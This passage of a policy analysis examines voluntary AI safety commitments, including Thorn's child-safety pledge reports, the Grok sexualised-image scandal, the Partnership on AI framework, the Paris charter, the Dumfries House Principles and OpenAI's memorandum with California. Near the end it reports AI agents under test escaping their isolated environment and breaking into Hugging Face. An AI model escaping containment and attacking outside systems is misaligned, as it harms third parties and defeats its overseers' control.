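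Thorn also supplies detection tools to some of the companies whose reports it collects. OpenAI uses Thorn's CSAM classifier and its Safer service, while Mistral AI used Safer to check uploads and then stopped. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) also lists Thorn among the bodies whose feedback shaped its policy proposals, and Thorn's chief executive, Julie Cordua, took part in a discussion that De Guzman (2026), in *OpenAI Forum*, publicised on Thorn's website. These ties give Thorn technical knowledge that an outsider would lack, but they could also bias its judgement. It could be too lenient for fear of losing a client, or too severe because its advice that companies need specialised CSAM tools favours products like its own. The published reports contain no clear sign of either bias.

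### What the progress reports contain

Every signatory participated to some extent in the first annual round. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI participated least, because they gave Thorn only links to their own reports. The table shows what Portnoff and Simpson recorded for each company.

| Signatory | Main figures reported to Thorn | Main gaps listed by Thorn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 859 CSAM uploads found, all reported to NCMEC; all models tested | No list |
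| Google | Over 600 apparent CSAM uploads to its AI products in 2024; over 700,000 test responses evaluated | No list |
| Meta | No counts of detections or reports | No list |
| OpenAI | No counts of detections or reports | No list |
| Mistral AI | No CSAM uploads found; all training data filtered | No screening of outputs; no safeguards against users retraining its models for abuse |
| Civitai | 338,292 abusive prompts; 258 models built for CSAM removed; 21,842 accounts banned | No child-safety test before hosting a model; no matching against verified CSAM lists |
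| Invoke | 3,302 abusive prompts, all reported to NCMEC | No screening of uploaded or generated images |
| Metaphysic | No CSAM found in its data or outputs | No regular child-safety testing of models |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Links to their own reports only | No list |

These figures are hard to compare. Mistral AI's claim to have filtered all its training data, for instance, refers to a general nudity filter. Portnoff and Simpson point out that such filters can miss CSAM, which often has low production values, and exploitative pictures of clothed children. Mistral AI would not disclose how well its classifiers perform. Its count of zero could mean that nobody uploaded CSAM or that its system failed to recognise it.

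Invoke said it had found no case in which its prompt filter missed an abusive request, but it did not scan the images its software produced, where a miss would have been easiest to see. Civitai scanned generated images with detection models that it described as 75 to 80 per cent accurate. It found 191 AI-made abuse images but does not know how many it missed.

In October 2024, Civitai reported having prevented more than 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce CSAM. That running total fell to 380 in the annual report, which covers the whole period since Civitai joined. Civitai may have changed how it counts, but the annual report does not explain the difference, and an auditor would have asked about it.

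OpenAI separately publishes the number of reports it makes to NCMEC. The number rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 a year later, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a digest of press coverage. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597. The first increase is roughly 79-fold and the second about 69 per cent. Better detection would raise the number, but so would more users, more image uploads or more abuse. OpenAI also says it may file several reports about one user or one file. The figures show that the company finds and reports a great deal of material, but they don't show whether its models have become harder to misuse.

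Thorn nonetheless concluded from the first year's results that the approach is effective when companies apply it rigorously. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the reports contain no baseline from before the pledge and no count of failures. Some of the work also predates the pledge. Google, for example, has offered other companies free detection tools since 2014.

Civitai's record is the best evidence that the reporting had an effect. In July 2024 Thorn noted that Civitai did not assess the images its service generated, did not mark them as AI-made and had no strategy against nudifying tools. By January 2025 the company had begun to scan the images and had explicitly banned nudifying tools, and by April every image generated on its site carried data about its origin. Civitai estimated that moderation tools took about a quarter of its development time and nearly a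 fifth of its payroll. The pledge may not have been the only reason for the changes, since a site that hosts such models also risks prosecution and bad publicity, but within a year Civitai had closed or narrowed several of the specific gaps Thorn named. No similar comparison is possible for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI.

### Where signatories fell short

Several signatories had not done what they promised by April 2025, a year after most of them joined. Civitai still did not test models before hosting them or compare files with verified lists of known CSAM, two gaps Thorn had reported in July 2024. Civitai blamed the lack of model testing on a shortage of automated testing technology and suitable hardware, and said it was seeking a licence that would let it compare files with the lists. In October 2024 it had reported no new progress, citing other priorities. Thorn published this and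 continued to list the gaps, but the published reports record no further consequence for the company.

Metaphysic also reported no progress that October, because it was raising money. It had said it would begin regular safety testing in early 2025, but the annual report still listed the testing as missing, after only two trial runs. The risk was probably small, since only employees could use its models and people reviewed every output. Thorn again recorded the gap but apparently imposed no penalty.

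Anthropic told Thorn that it was still setting up hash-matching for its training data, a method that compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Searching training data for CSAM is one of the pledge's clearest duties, and it applies even though Anthropic's models did not produce images at the time. The annual report lists no gap for Anthropic because Thorn published no analysis of the company's answers.

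Google's searches found CSAM in datasets it was preparing in 2025, and it reported the material to NCMEC before training any models on them. This is the clearest example of a signatory doing what it promised. Federal law required Google to report the material once it found it, but not to look for it.

Mistral AI's answers suggest that it gave more weight to European law than to the pledge. In April 2024 it had promised to mark AI-made images and address child safety in its model documentation, but it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act before deciding how to do either. It had also not confirmed what safeguards its image supplier, Black Forest Labs, used. A signatory can offer its users a model from a company that never signed, in which case the pledge's effect depends on how carefully the signatory checks its supplier.

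Thorn treats the reports as one part of a longer plan, in which it wants standards bodies to turn the principles into rules that outside auditors can check, and governments to use them in legislation. A working group Thorn helped establish at IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standards, voted in September 2025 to put a draft standard to a ballot. In December Thorn (2025) announced a protocol on AI-generated abuse material, written with the British government's AI Security Institute. Neither the draft standard nor the protocol by itself gives Thorn the right to inspect a signatory.

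### Grok and the developer that did not sign

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The images of minors apparently broke xAI's acceptable-use policy, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that xAI stayed silent for days. An apology circulated, but Grok had generated it at a user's request. On 3 January X threatened to suspend people who prompted Grok for illegal content, but it offered no changes to the chatbot, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

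The scale is uncertain. According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which some 23,000 probably depicted minors. Musk said Grok had produced no naked images of children. Even if that is true, a sexualised picture of a clothed child can be exploitative and, in some cases, illegal.

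If xAI had signed the pledge, it would have promised to test its models for the kind of misuse behind the scandal and to block abusive requests and results. The pledge's definition of exploitation material includes any image that sexualises a child, so it would have covered pictures that a prosecutor might struggle to bring under the criminal definition of CSAM. But the pledge protects only children, and on the OECD entry's figures, more than 99 per cent of the images were of adults.

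Government pressure on xAI grew quickly. France called the content "clearly illegal" on 2 January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January, and Common Sense Media welcomed it in its *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images* (2026). By mid-January, the British regulator Ofcom was also investigating, and the European Commission had asked X to keep its internal records on Grok until the end of 2026.

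The company tightened its rules in stages. It limited image generation and editing in the second week of January. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that, on the day Bonta announced his investigation, the company said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) describes a further restriction on generating images of real people in a state of undress, but only where such images were illegal. The public outcry and the official investigations came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

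xAI had made no promise to Thorn. In its August review of the first half of 2026, Thorn did not mention xAI or Grok, but said it had worked with partners to draw attention to the dangers of nudifying tools. Common Sense Media, which also had no agreement with xAI, tested Grok independently. Its risk assessment rated the chatbot unsafe for teenagers, partly because it was poor at identifying users under 18 (Common Sense Media, 2026).

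Signing the pledge might not have prevented the scandal. xAI already had a written rule against sexualising children, and its product still generated images that violated the rule. The pledge would also have required xAI to test and to report yearly, but xAI could have met the reporting requirement by linking to its own document. The first report covering late December would probably have appeared many months after the images did.

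The scandal also doesn't prove that signing made the signatories' models safer. A developer that wants looser limits on sexual content has less reason to join, so weak safeguards may explain why xAI didn't sign. The pledge carried no penalty for staying out. Thorn urges every AI company to join, but a company that refuses keeps the same access to customers and computing power as one that signs.

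## Three codes convened by non-profit bodies

Thorn could tell Civitai exactly which safeguards it lacked, partly because Thorn's pledge covers a single kind of abuse. Three other non-profits have brought frontier developers together on codes that cover wider subjects: AI-made media (Partnership on AI, 2023), children's use of AI (Paris Peace Forum, November 2026) and AI in general (Ditchley Foundation, December 2026). All three codes have many parties, and none appears to give a civil-society group a promise it could enforce against a company.

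### The Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media

The Partnership on AI (PAI) brings together technology companies, news organisations, academics and civil-society groups. Its 2023 framework covers synthetic media, meaning pictures, sound and video generated or altered, usually with AI.

*PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, from the Partnership on AI, contains twenty practices. Three apply to everyone, six to builders of the technology, two to people who create media with it and nine to those who publish or distribute that media. OpenAI is mainly a builder, so under the code it should explain to users what its tools can do, give them ways to mark what they make and publish a policy on acceptable uses. The mark can be a visible label or something hidden in the file, such as a watermark or a record of origin.

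Most of the builders' practices leave a lot to the company's judgement. Builders should "make best efforts" to apply hidden marks. They should also take steps towards technology that is "as forensically detectable as possible for manipulation, without stifling innovation in photorealism". A developer whose fakes were hard to detect could cite the words about innovation as its excuse.

PAI says that more than 100 stakeholders from industry, journalism, universities and civil society gave feedback on the text. This gave them less power than Common Sense Media had in its talks with OpenAI, where it could refuse a clause. PAI also keeps control of later changes. It planned to review the framework every year, and its steering committee on media integrity can call for a review at any time.

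Eighteen organisations came to support the framework, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Adobe, the BBC, the human-rights organisation WITNESS, and the non-profits Thorn and Meedan. WITNESS, Thorn and Meedan accepted the same text as the companies, so WITNESS took on duties of its own but gained no special claim on OpenAI. If OpenAI ignored a practice, WITNESS would be in much the same position as any other critic.

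The framework contains no penalties, and PAI says it will not audit or certify anyone. It asks readers to think of the document as "like a constitution, not a set of laws", though most constitutions are backed by courts and the framework has no equivalent.

### What the case reports disclose

A supporter's two definite duties are to take part in PAI's "community of practice" and to contribute a case example or analysis every year on how the framework works in its own technology or products.

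The Partnership on AI's *PAI celebrates 1 year anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework* introduced the first round of these reports. OpenAI described how it was building disclosure into every image made by DALL-E, its image generator. TikTok described its new labels for AI content, and the voice-cloning company Respeecher explained how it prevents misuse. In November 2024 the Partnership on AI (2024) published five more reports, from Meta, Microsoft, Thorn, the image-authentication company Truepic and researchers at Stanford, all about labels that viewers can see.

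Each organisation wrote about an example of its own, so the reports are better evidence of what companies were willing to show than of how often their safeguards failed. Even the most critical report contained no criticism of a supporter. The Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery* summarises WITNESS's contribution on a social media account that used AI to picture how children who disappeared under Argentina's military junta might look today. WITNESS accepted that the project had creative intentions but objected that it did not clearly tell viewers the pictures were synthetic.

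A case report can still be useful to an outsider when it is more specific than the framework. A promise of "best efforts" is hard to disprove, but anyone can test a claim that every DALL-E image carries a hidden record by generating some images and inspecting the files. The test works only on the original files, because a screenshot doesn't copy the record. PAI acknowledges in the framework that durable marking is still an unsolved research problem.

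The duty to report yearly seems to have shrunk to a single report. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's interview *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, PAI said it had required each of the 18 signatories to contribute "a case study". PAI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* announced the final round, which included Google, and reported that all 18 had submitted one. Under the framework's original terms, the organisations in the first round would have owed a second report about a year later. PAI organised the rounds itself, so it probably relaxed the duty rather than letting companies defy it. Thorn likewise let Civitai report yearly instead of quarterly.

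PAI drew its conclusions in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (June 2025), which groups its recommendations under seven themes and describes the 18 cases as a "limited sample". In August 2026 the framework was still on PAI's website, including the yearly reporting duty, but PAI had apparently not begun another round of reports. The framework remains available as guidance, but without the only routine that required supporters to account for themselves in public.

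### Whether any supporter has broken the framework

PAI does not appear to have found any supporter in breach. This is weak evidence of compliance, because PAI does not look for breaches and the framework has no complaints procedure.

The dispute over Sora 2 shows how hard it would be to establish a breach, even in a well-publicised case. OpenAI had by then published its case report, and Bryan Cranston's complaint concerned a subject the framework covers at length. PAI lists depicting real people doing things they never did among the techniques that can cause harm, and it expects the creators of such material to explain how they obtained the subject's consent. But the six practices for builders do not require builders to obtain consent, so OpenAI could have replied that consent was its users' responsibility.

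A performer might then have turned to a practice that applies to everybody, which calls for "reasonable mitigation strategies" when people use these techniques "in order to cause harm". But a fan who puts a famous actor into a joke video may not intend any harm, so the practice might not apply. Even if it did, nobody has the job of deciding whether OpenAI complied. OpenAI could have cited the safeguards it agreed to develop with SAG-AFTRA, and the performer could have answered that reasonable safeguards would have been in place before the launch.

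### Why Access Now left

A civil-society group that thinks PAI is too lenient with its corporate members can argue from inside or resign. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It had joined with reservations. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it welcomed ethical principles but called them only a first step and said governments had to match them with binding safeguards.

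In its resignation letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" within PAI. It also wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", a passage Ben Green quoted on Twitter. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Access Now had also concluded that PAI was unlikely to support a ban on facial recognition, and it wanted to put its effort where more governments were becoming open to one.

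The letter is one member's judgement, and it predates the synthetic-media framework by more than two years. WITNESS, Meedan and Thorn later decided that the framework was worth supporting. Still, the complaint about companies' attitudes is hard to answer from the case reports, because a company can describe a good practice without showing that PAI influenced it. OpenAI might well have marked DALL-E's images anyway. The disagreement over facial recognition also suggests that any convenor that needs both companies and their critics to take part will find it difficult to support banning a product that some of its members may want to sell.

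### The Paris charter on AI for children

The Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children came out on 10 November 2026 at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual gathering on global governance. OpenAI announced that it had signed. The news agency AFP described the charter as non-binding and named OpenAI and Anthropic among its supporters (Boursorama, 2026).

At the same event, more than 50 countries backed a separate text, the Children First declaration, according to ABC Color's *Más de 50 países se comprometen a situar derechos de infancia* (2026). The declaration covers health, nutrition, education, protection and psychological wellbeing, with results due by 2045. The companies' commitments are in the charter.

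AFP saw the charter and reported these commitments:

- Signatories will build in a high level of safety, privacy and security by design and by default.
- They will adapt their AI products to the different stages of children's development.
- Their tools must not create child sexual abuse material or sexual content without the consent of the person shown.
- A research programme will improve independent knowledge of the risks and opportunities of AI for young users.

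Before the Forum, the French government had described stronger commitments. The presidency said that companies would commit to independent evaluations of AI systems on the market and give access to data about their models, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). Macron added that they would accept the principle of "pre-audit" and "pre-certification", with a study of each model before children could use it. Neither AFP's account of the charter nor OpenAI's mentions pre-certification. Accepting it would be a much larger concession than promising a high level of safety, because an outsider could then delay a release that would otherwise be the company's decision.

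Civil-society groups influenced the charter at least indirectly. It adopts several proposals from a French commission of nine experts, whose 55 hearings included health professionals, researchers, companies and child-protection associations. No published account names a group as an author, or identifies a monitor or a penalty for breach.

The charter is also closer to a pledge to governments than one might expect from its non-profit host. In July 2026 France, Spain and Kenya launched a coalition of states on children and AI, which the French foreign ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) presented as a way to secure "safe, secure and rights-respecting" systems. By September the coalition had a plan under which AI systems meant to benefit children would eventually need authorisation before going on sale, according to El Balad's *إطلاق خارطة طريق لتحالف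 حقوق الطفل وحمايته في عصر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Until then it wanted companies to act quickly and voluntarily, and it had scheduled the first commitments for the Paris Peace Forum.

Developers who signed therefore had possible legislation in view, and the French presidency said openly that the charter should inform lawmaking in France and the European Union. Signing gives a company a chance to influence the rules and appear cooperative while governments write them. It may also make a later law harder for the company to oppose, since it has already publicly endorsed the law's aims.

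### Eight million euros and the independence of the research

The funding pledge is the best-defined part of the Paris agreement. AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, together with organisations working on AI safety, pledged 8 million euros (about 8.9 million dollars) for research on AI and child development, The National reported. ABC Color lists Common Sense Media among the initiative's backers. In *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, OpenAI committed 2 million dollars, which would be a little under a quarter of the total if this counts towards the 8 million euros. OpenAI had reportedly pledged at least five times as much to the California ballot campaign in January.

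OpenAI says that, to protect the independence of the research, the research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish even negative or inconclusive findings. The publication rule addresses a familiar problem with industry-funded science, in which a sponsor lets unwelcome studies go unpublished, even if it falsifies nothing.

A funder can also influence research before it reaches any conclusions, by choosing which questions to fund, which data to share and whether to renew a grant. In its announcement, OpenAI does not explain who chooses the projects or what happens if a company refuses a researcher's request for data. For example, if a developer withheld usage records from a team studying whether long chatbot conversations make lonely teenagers lonelier, the team would have to rely on volunteers' memories. It would be free to publish its results, but they might be inconclusive.

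The subject of the research makes these gaps more serious. OpenAI says its money will support tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children. The coalition of states, which the research network sits under, wants shared evaluation methods so that governments can one day decide which products to authorise. The companies may therefore be helping to pay for tests that their products will later have to pass. The tests may still be good, and the researchers need the developers' technical knowledge, but the companies have a strong interest in which risks the tests measure.

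Common Sense Media has financial ties to two of the developers involved: it lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit arm, among the funders of its Youth AI Safety Institute. After the California deal, it was unclear whether any such ties existed. The group says that the institute alone is responsible for its standards and evaluations and has complete editorial independence, and it has published critical assessments of leading chatbots, including ChatGPT. Like the safeguards in Paris, editorial independence protects the content of a report better than it protects the institute from concern about future funding.

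### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited about 60 people from the technology industry to Dumfries House in Scotland, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. They discussed whether they could agree on principles for AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on relations between Britain and the United States, then ran confidential talks. It published the result on 4 December, the day the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

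Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists all ten principles, which in brief are these:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and must not go unchecked.
5. Humans must remain responsible where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles hold in the physical world as well as the digital one.
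7. AI must be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. It can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

Several of these are claims rather than promises, such as the statement that AI is an engine of progress, so a company cannot break them. The supporting text is more specific in places, calling for rigorous testing before deployment and for investment in ways to detect and reduce risks. It also says that "red lines" on biological weapons, on AI that copies itself without human involvement and on attacks on critical systems will require international agreement, which leaves the hardest limits to governments. The same passage says that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account, but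 the published extracts don't identify who would do it.

Alex LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, writes that Ditchley drafted the framework, while Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped develop it. Infobae also names Microsoft and Amazon. Ditchley may have written drafts that the companies commented on. The king spoke of robust debate and occasional disagreement, but because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell what the companies refused. In California, by contrast, anyone could compare the merged ballot measure with the two earlier proposals and see what each side had given up.

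It is also unclear whether the principles have any formal signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) cites the BBC as reporting that the companies agreed to the principles, but says that none has formally signed. According to royal sources it cites, the companies showed voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the reception. Freedom Bunker is a much less established source than IAPP, which published LaCasse's article, but its account fits the launch statement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), which quotes supporters but doesn't list signatories. The safest description is that the companies publicly agreed to the text.

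No published account names a consumer or public-interest group among the drafters. Infobae reports that people from civil society and philanthropy, whom it does not name, attended the palace reception, but the text was finished by then. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles, but the academy is a professional body, not a consumer group. Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed them. He told the BBC that companies could not go on deciding alone what happens, and that it was time governments listened to their warnings. A public-interest group could have taken part in the confidential talks without saying so, but one that had won a concession would have had good reason to announce it, if only to hold the companies to it. On the available evidence, this is the furthest of the three codes from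 a deal with civil society.

The companies had little to fear from refusing, because Ditchley was not threatening a boycott or a ballot measure. The attraction seems to have been mostly prestige. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, an Associated Press report, quotes Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI on the cachet of an invitation to Buckingham Palace. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, the reward was small and the threatened harm close to zero, which is enough to change a company's practice only when the change is almost no burden.

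Ditchley says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. Freedom Bunker reports that the principles include no enforcement and no duty to report. They therefore have fewer compliance mechanisms than the White House accord of September 2026, which at least calls for internal controls and outside auditors. A global agreement on AI could still provide a backstop. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify one at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and he may quote the Dumfries House text to developers that have endorsed it.

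### Testing one clause from each code

The Paris charter and the Dumfries House Principles are too new to have a track record. The principles appeared less than four weeks after the charter, and no published evidence shows that either has yet changed what a company does. For now, outsiders can only read the texts and consider what would count as a breach.

PAI's framework is the easiest of the three codes to check. One of its practices tells builders to provide "a published, accessible policy" on the ethical use of their technology. Anyone can look for the policy on the company's website, and if there is none, the company has broken the clause. The same practice expects providers to "seek to enforce" the policy, which is much harder to check, because banned content may appear on a platform whether the company tried to stop it or not. The requirement to publish a policy also demands little.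 xAI's acceptable-use policy would have met it throughout the Grok scandal.

The Paris charter includes a promise of a high level of safety, privacy and security by design and by default. An outsider could test this by opening an account as a 13-year-old and writing down the settings. Suppose the chatbot stores the child's conversations and uses them for training unless somebody switches this off. The tester could argue that the child's privacy is not protected "by default". The company could answer that it already provides a high level of privacy by removing names and encrypting the data. Without a definition of "high", neither side can prove its case. Adam's Law avoids this problem by stating its time limits in hours.

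The charter's ban on certain sexual content is easier to apply, since one confirmed image would be strong evidence of a breach. But outsiders would struggle to find such an image by testing. The legal bar on test images that Meta described to Thorn would apply to them too, and an adult who uploads her own photograph to test the tool has consented to the result, so it would not show a breach. Outsiders would mostly learn of a breach after a real victim had come forward.

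The most concrete passage in the Dumfries House text requires humans to make any decision to kill or convict people or to deny them care or liberty, and their part must be real rather than a ceremonial signature. A health insurer might use a developer's model to recommend which treatments to refuse, and have one employee approve 400 refusals in an eight-hour day. The employee would have 72 seconds for each, which looks ceremonial. A patient who received a refusal letter would need the insurer's internal records to discover this. Those records would be evidence against the insurer, which never agreed to the principles. The developer could say that it had only supplied the model, and nothing in the published passages makes a developer responsible for how customers use its model.

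## OpenAI's conditions with California's attorney general

A year before the Paris and Dumfries House texts appeared, OpenAI signed a two-party agreement with the State of California that specifies which court will hear disputes about it. The agreement settled whether a charity would continue to control OpenAI. Non-profit groups had campaigned over that question for months, but none of them signed the agreement.

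### Why a state could bargain with OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit, to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which would have a stated public mission but would no longer be under the non-profit's control. OpenAI had reason to hurry because SoftBank could reduce its investment in a $40 billion funding round if the company did not change its structure by the end of 2025.

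A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who misuse its assets, so American states leave much of that enforcement to their attorneys general. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities. Because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Either attorney general could have gone to court over the recapitalization plan, and a long dispute might have cost OpenAI part of its funding, which gave them leverage that no children's charity has.

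In April 2025 more than 50 non-profits, foundations and labour groups petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI and halt its restructuring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation led the petition. The signatories doubted that OpenAI's charitable assets would be safe, and feared that other start-ups would use non-profit status for private gain. *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, also asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to reject a version of the plan.

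On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, credited "civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says its nonprofit will remain in control of its for-profit business* (2025). The San Francisco Foundation replied that OpenAI still had not addressed the non-profit's independence from profit-seeking. It is hard to say how much the groups contributed to the reversal, because Meta had also objected to the plan, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, and Delaware credited only the two attorneys general in its account.

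### What the memorandum requires

In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The restructuring took effect the next day.

The first group of conditions concerns control. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special "Class N" shares in the company. While it holds them, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell material assets. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not give it the sole right to do so. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of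 legal and AI-policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee. The Foundation owned 26 per cent of the company when the deal closed, so removing a director against its wishes would have required the votes of about nine-tenths of the other owners' shares.

The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. The committee's right to approve the company's safety decisions comes from a separate contract, which OpenAI must give to the attorney general but need not publish.

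Several conditions have dates or intervals attached:

- Within a year of the restructuring, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter must sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
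- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in its special rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.

The 21 days do not start until the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. Other conditions are far looser. For instance, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, which almost any new safety feature would satisfy.

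Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, so OpenAI can't withdraw on its own the way it could from the White House commitments. But the memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would have to decide the remedy for a breach. The notice clause also gives the attorney general time to respond but no veto. If he opposed a change of control, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court.

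A more serious weakness is that the control conditions last only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice, but the memorandum doesn't require the attorney general's consent.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly the same terms as California in return for a formal statement that she did not object. The main difference is that only California requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and give notice before moving them. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings's warning that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

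### The first year

When the deal was announced, experts disagreed about how much power the Foundation would have. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said he expected the Foundation's safety committee to play a "pretty active role". Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because nobody had seen the non-profit impose its values on the business.

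Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 partly answers Weissman. Kolter said the committee had formally requested two delays to models and had caused others by asking for more data, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best evidence that one of the conditions affected OpenAI's conduct. But the committee had this power before the memorandum, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why.

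In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not public whether anyone told the safety committee. Continuing the test was the kind of decision in which OpenAI had promised to put the mission first, but outsiders cannot tell whether commercial pressure influenced it.

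Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in early September. These were its verdicts on the main ones:

| Commitment | Verdict, September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Foundation appoints the company's directors | Compliant |
| Safety committee can halt a release | Compliant |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially non-compliant |
| Company supplies the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably requires | Potentially non-compliant |
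| Majority of the company's directors are independent | Potentially non-compliant |
| Second director sits only on the Foundation's board | To be determined |
| Annual public report | To be determined; none published yet |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | Presumed compliant |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | Presumed compliant |

Of the 20 conditions, the group rated five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant". "Presumed compliant" mostly means that the group had seen no sign of a breach but had little information. The attorney general can ask OpenAI about those eight, while civil-society groups have to wait for the company to publish something or for documents to come out in a trial.

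Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, and his office then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued, alleging that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

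Neither news report mentions a claim for breach of the memorandum. Bonta could have sued over a nuisance or unfair practices without the memorandum, which preserves each side's rights in other litigation. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If that allegation, which no court has yet tested, is true, the regular meetings did not give the state the information it needed.

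### Checking the critics' report card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, released by critics in November 2026, graded OpenAI's first year. The critics were evidently EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, since the card mentions a letter they sent Bonta in May, and that letter came from the coalition.

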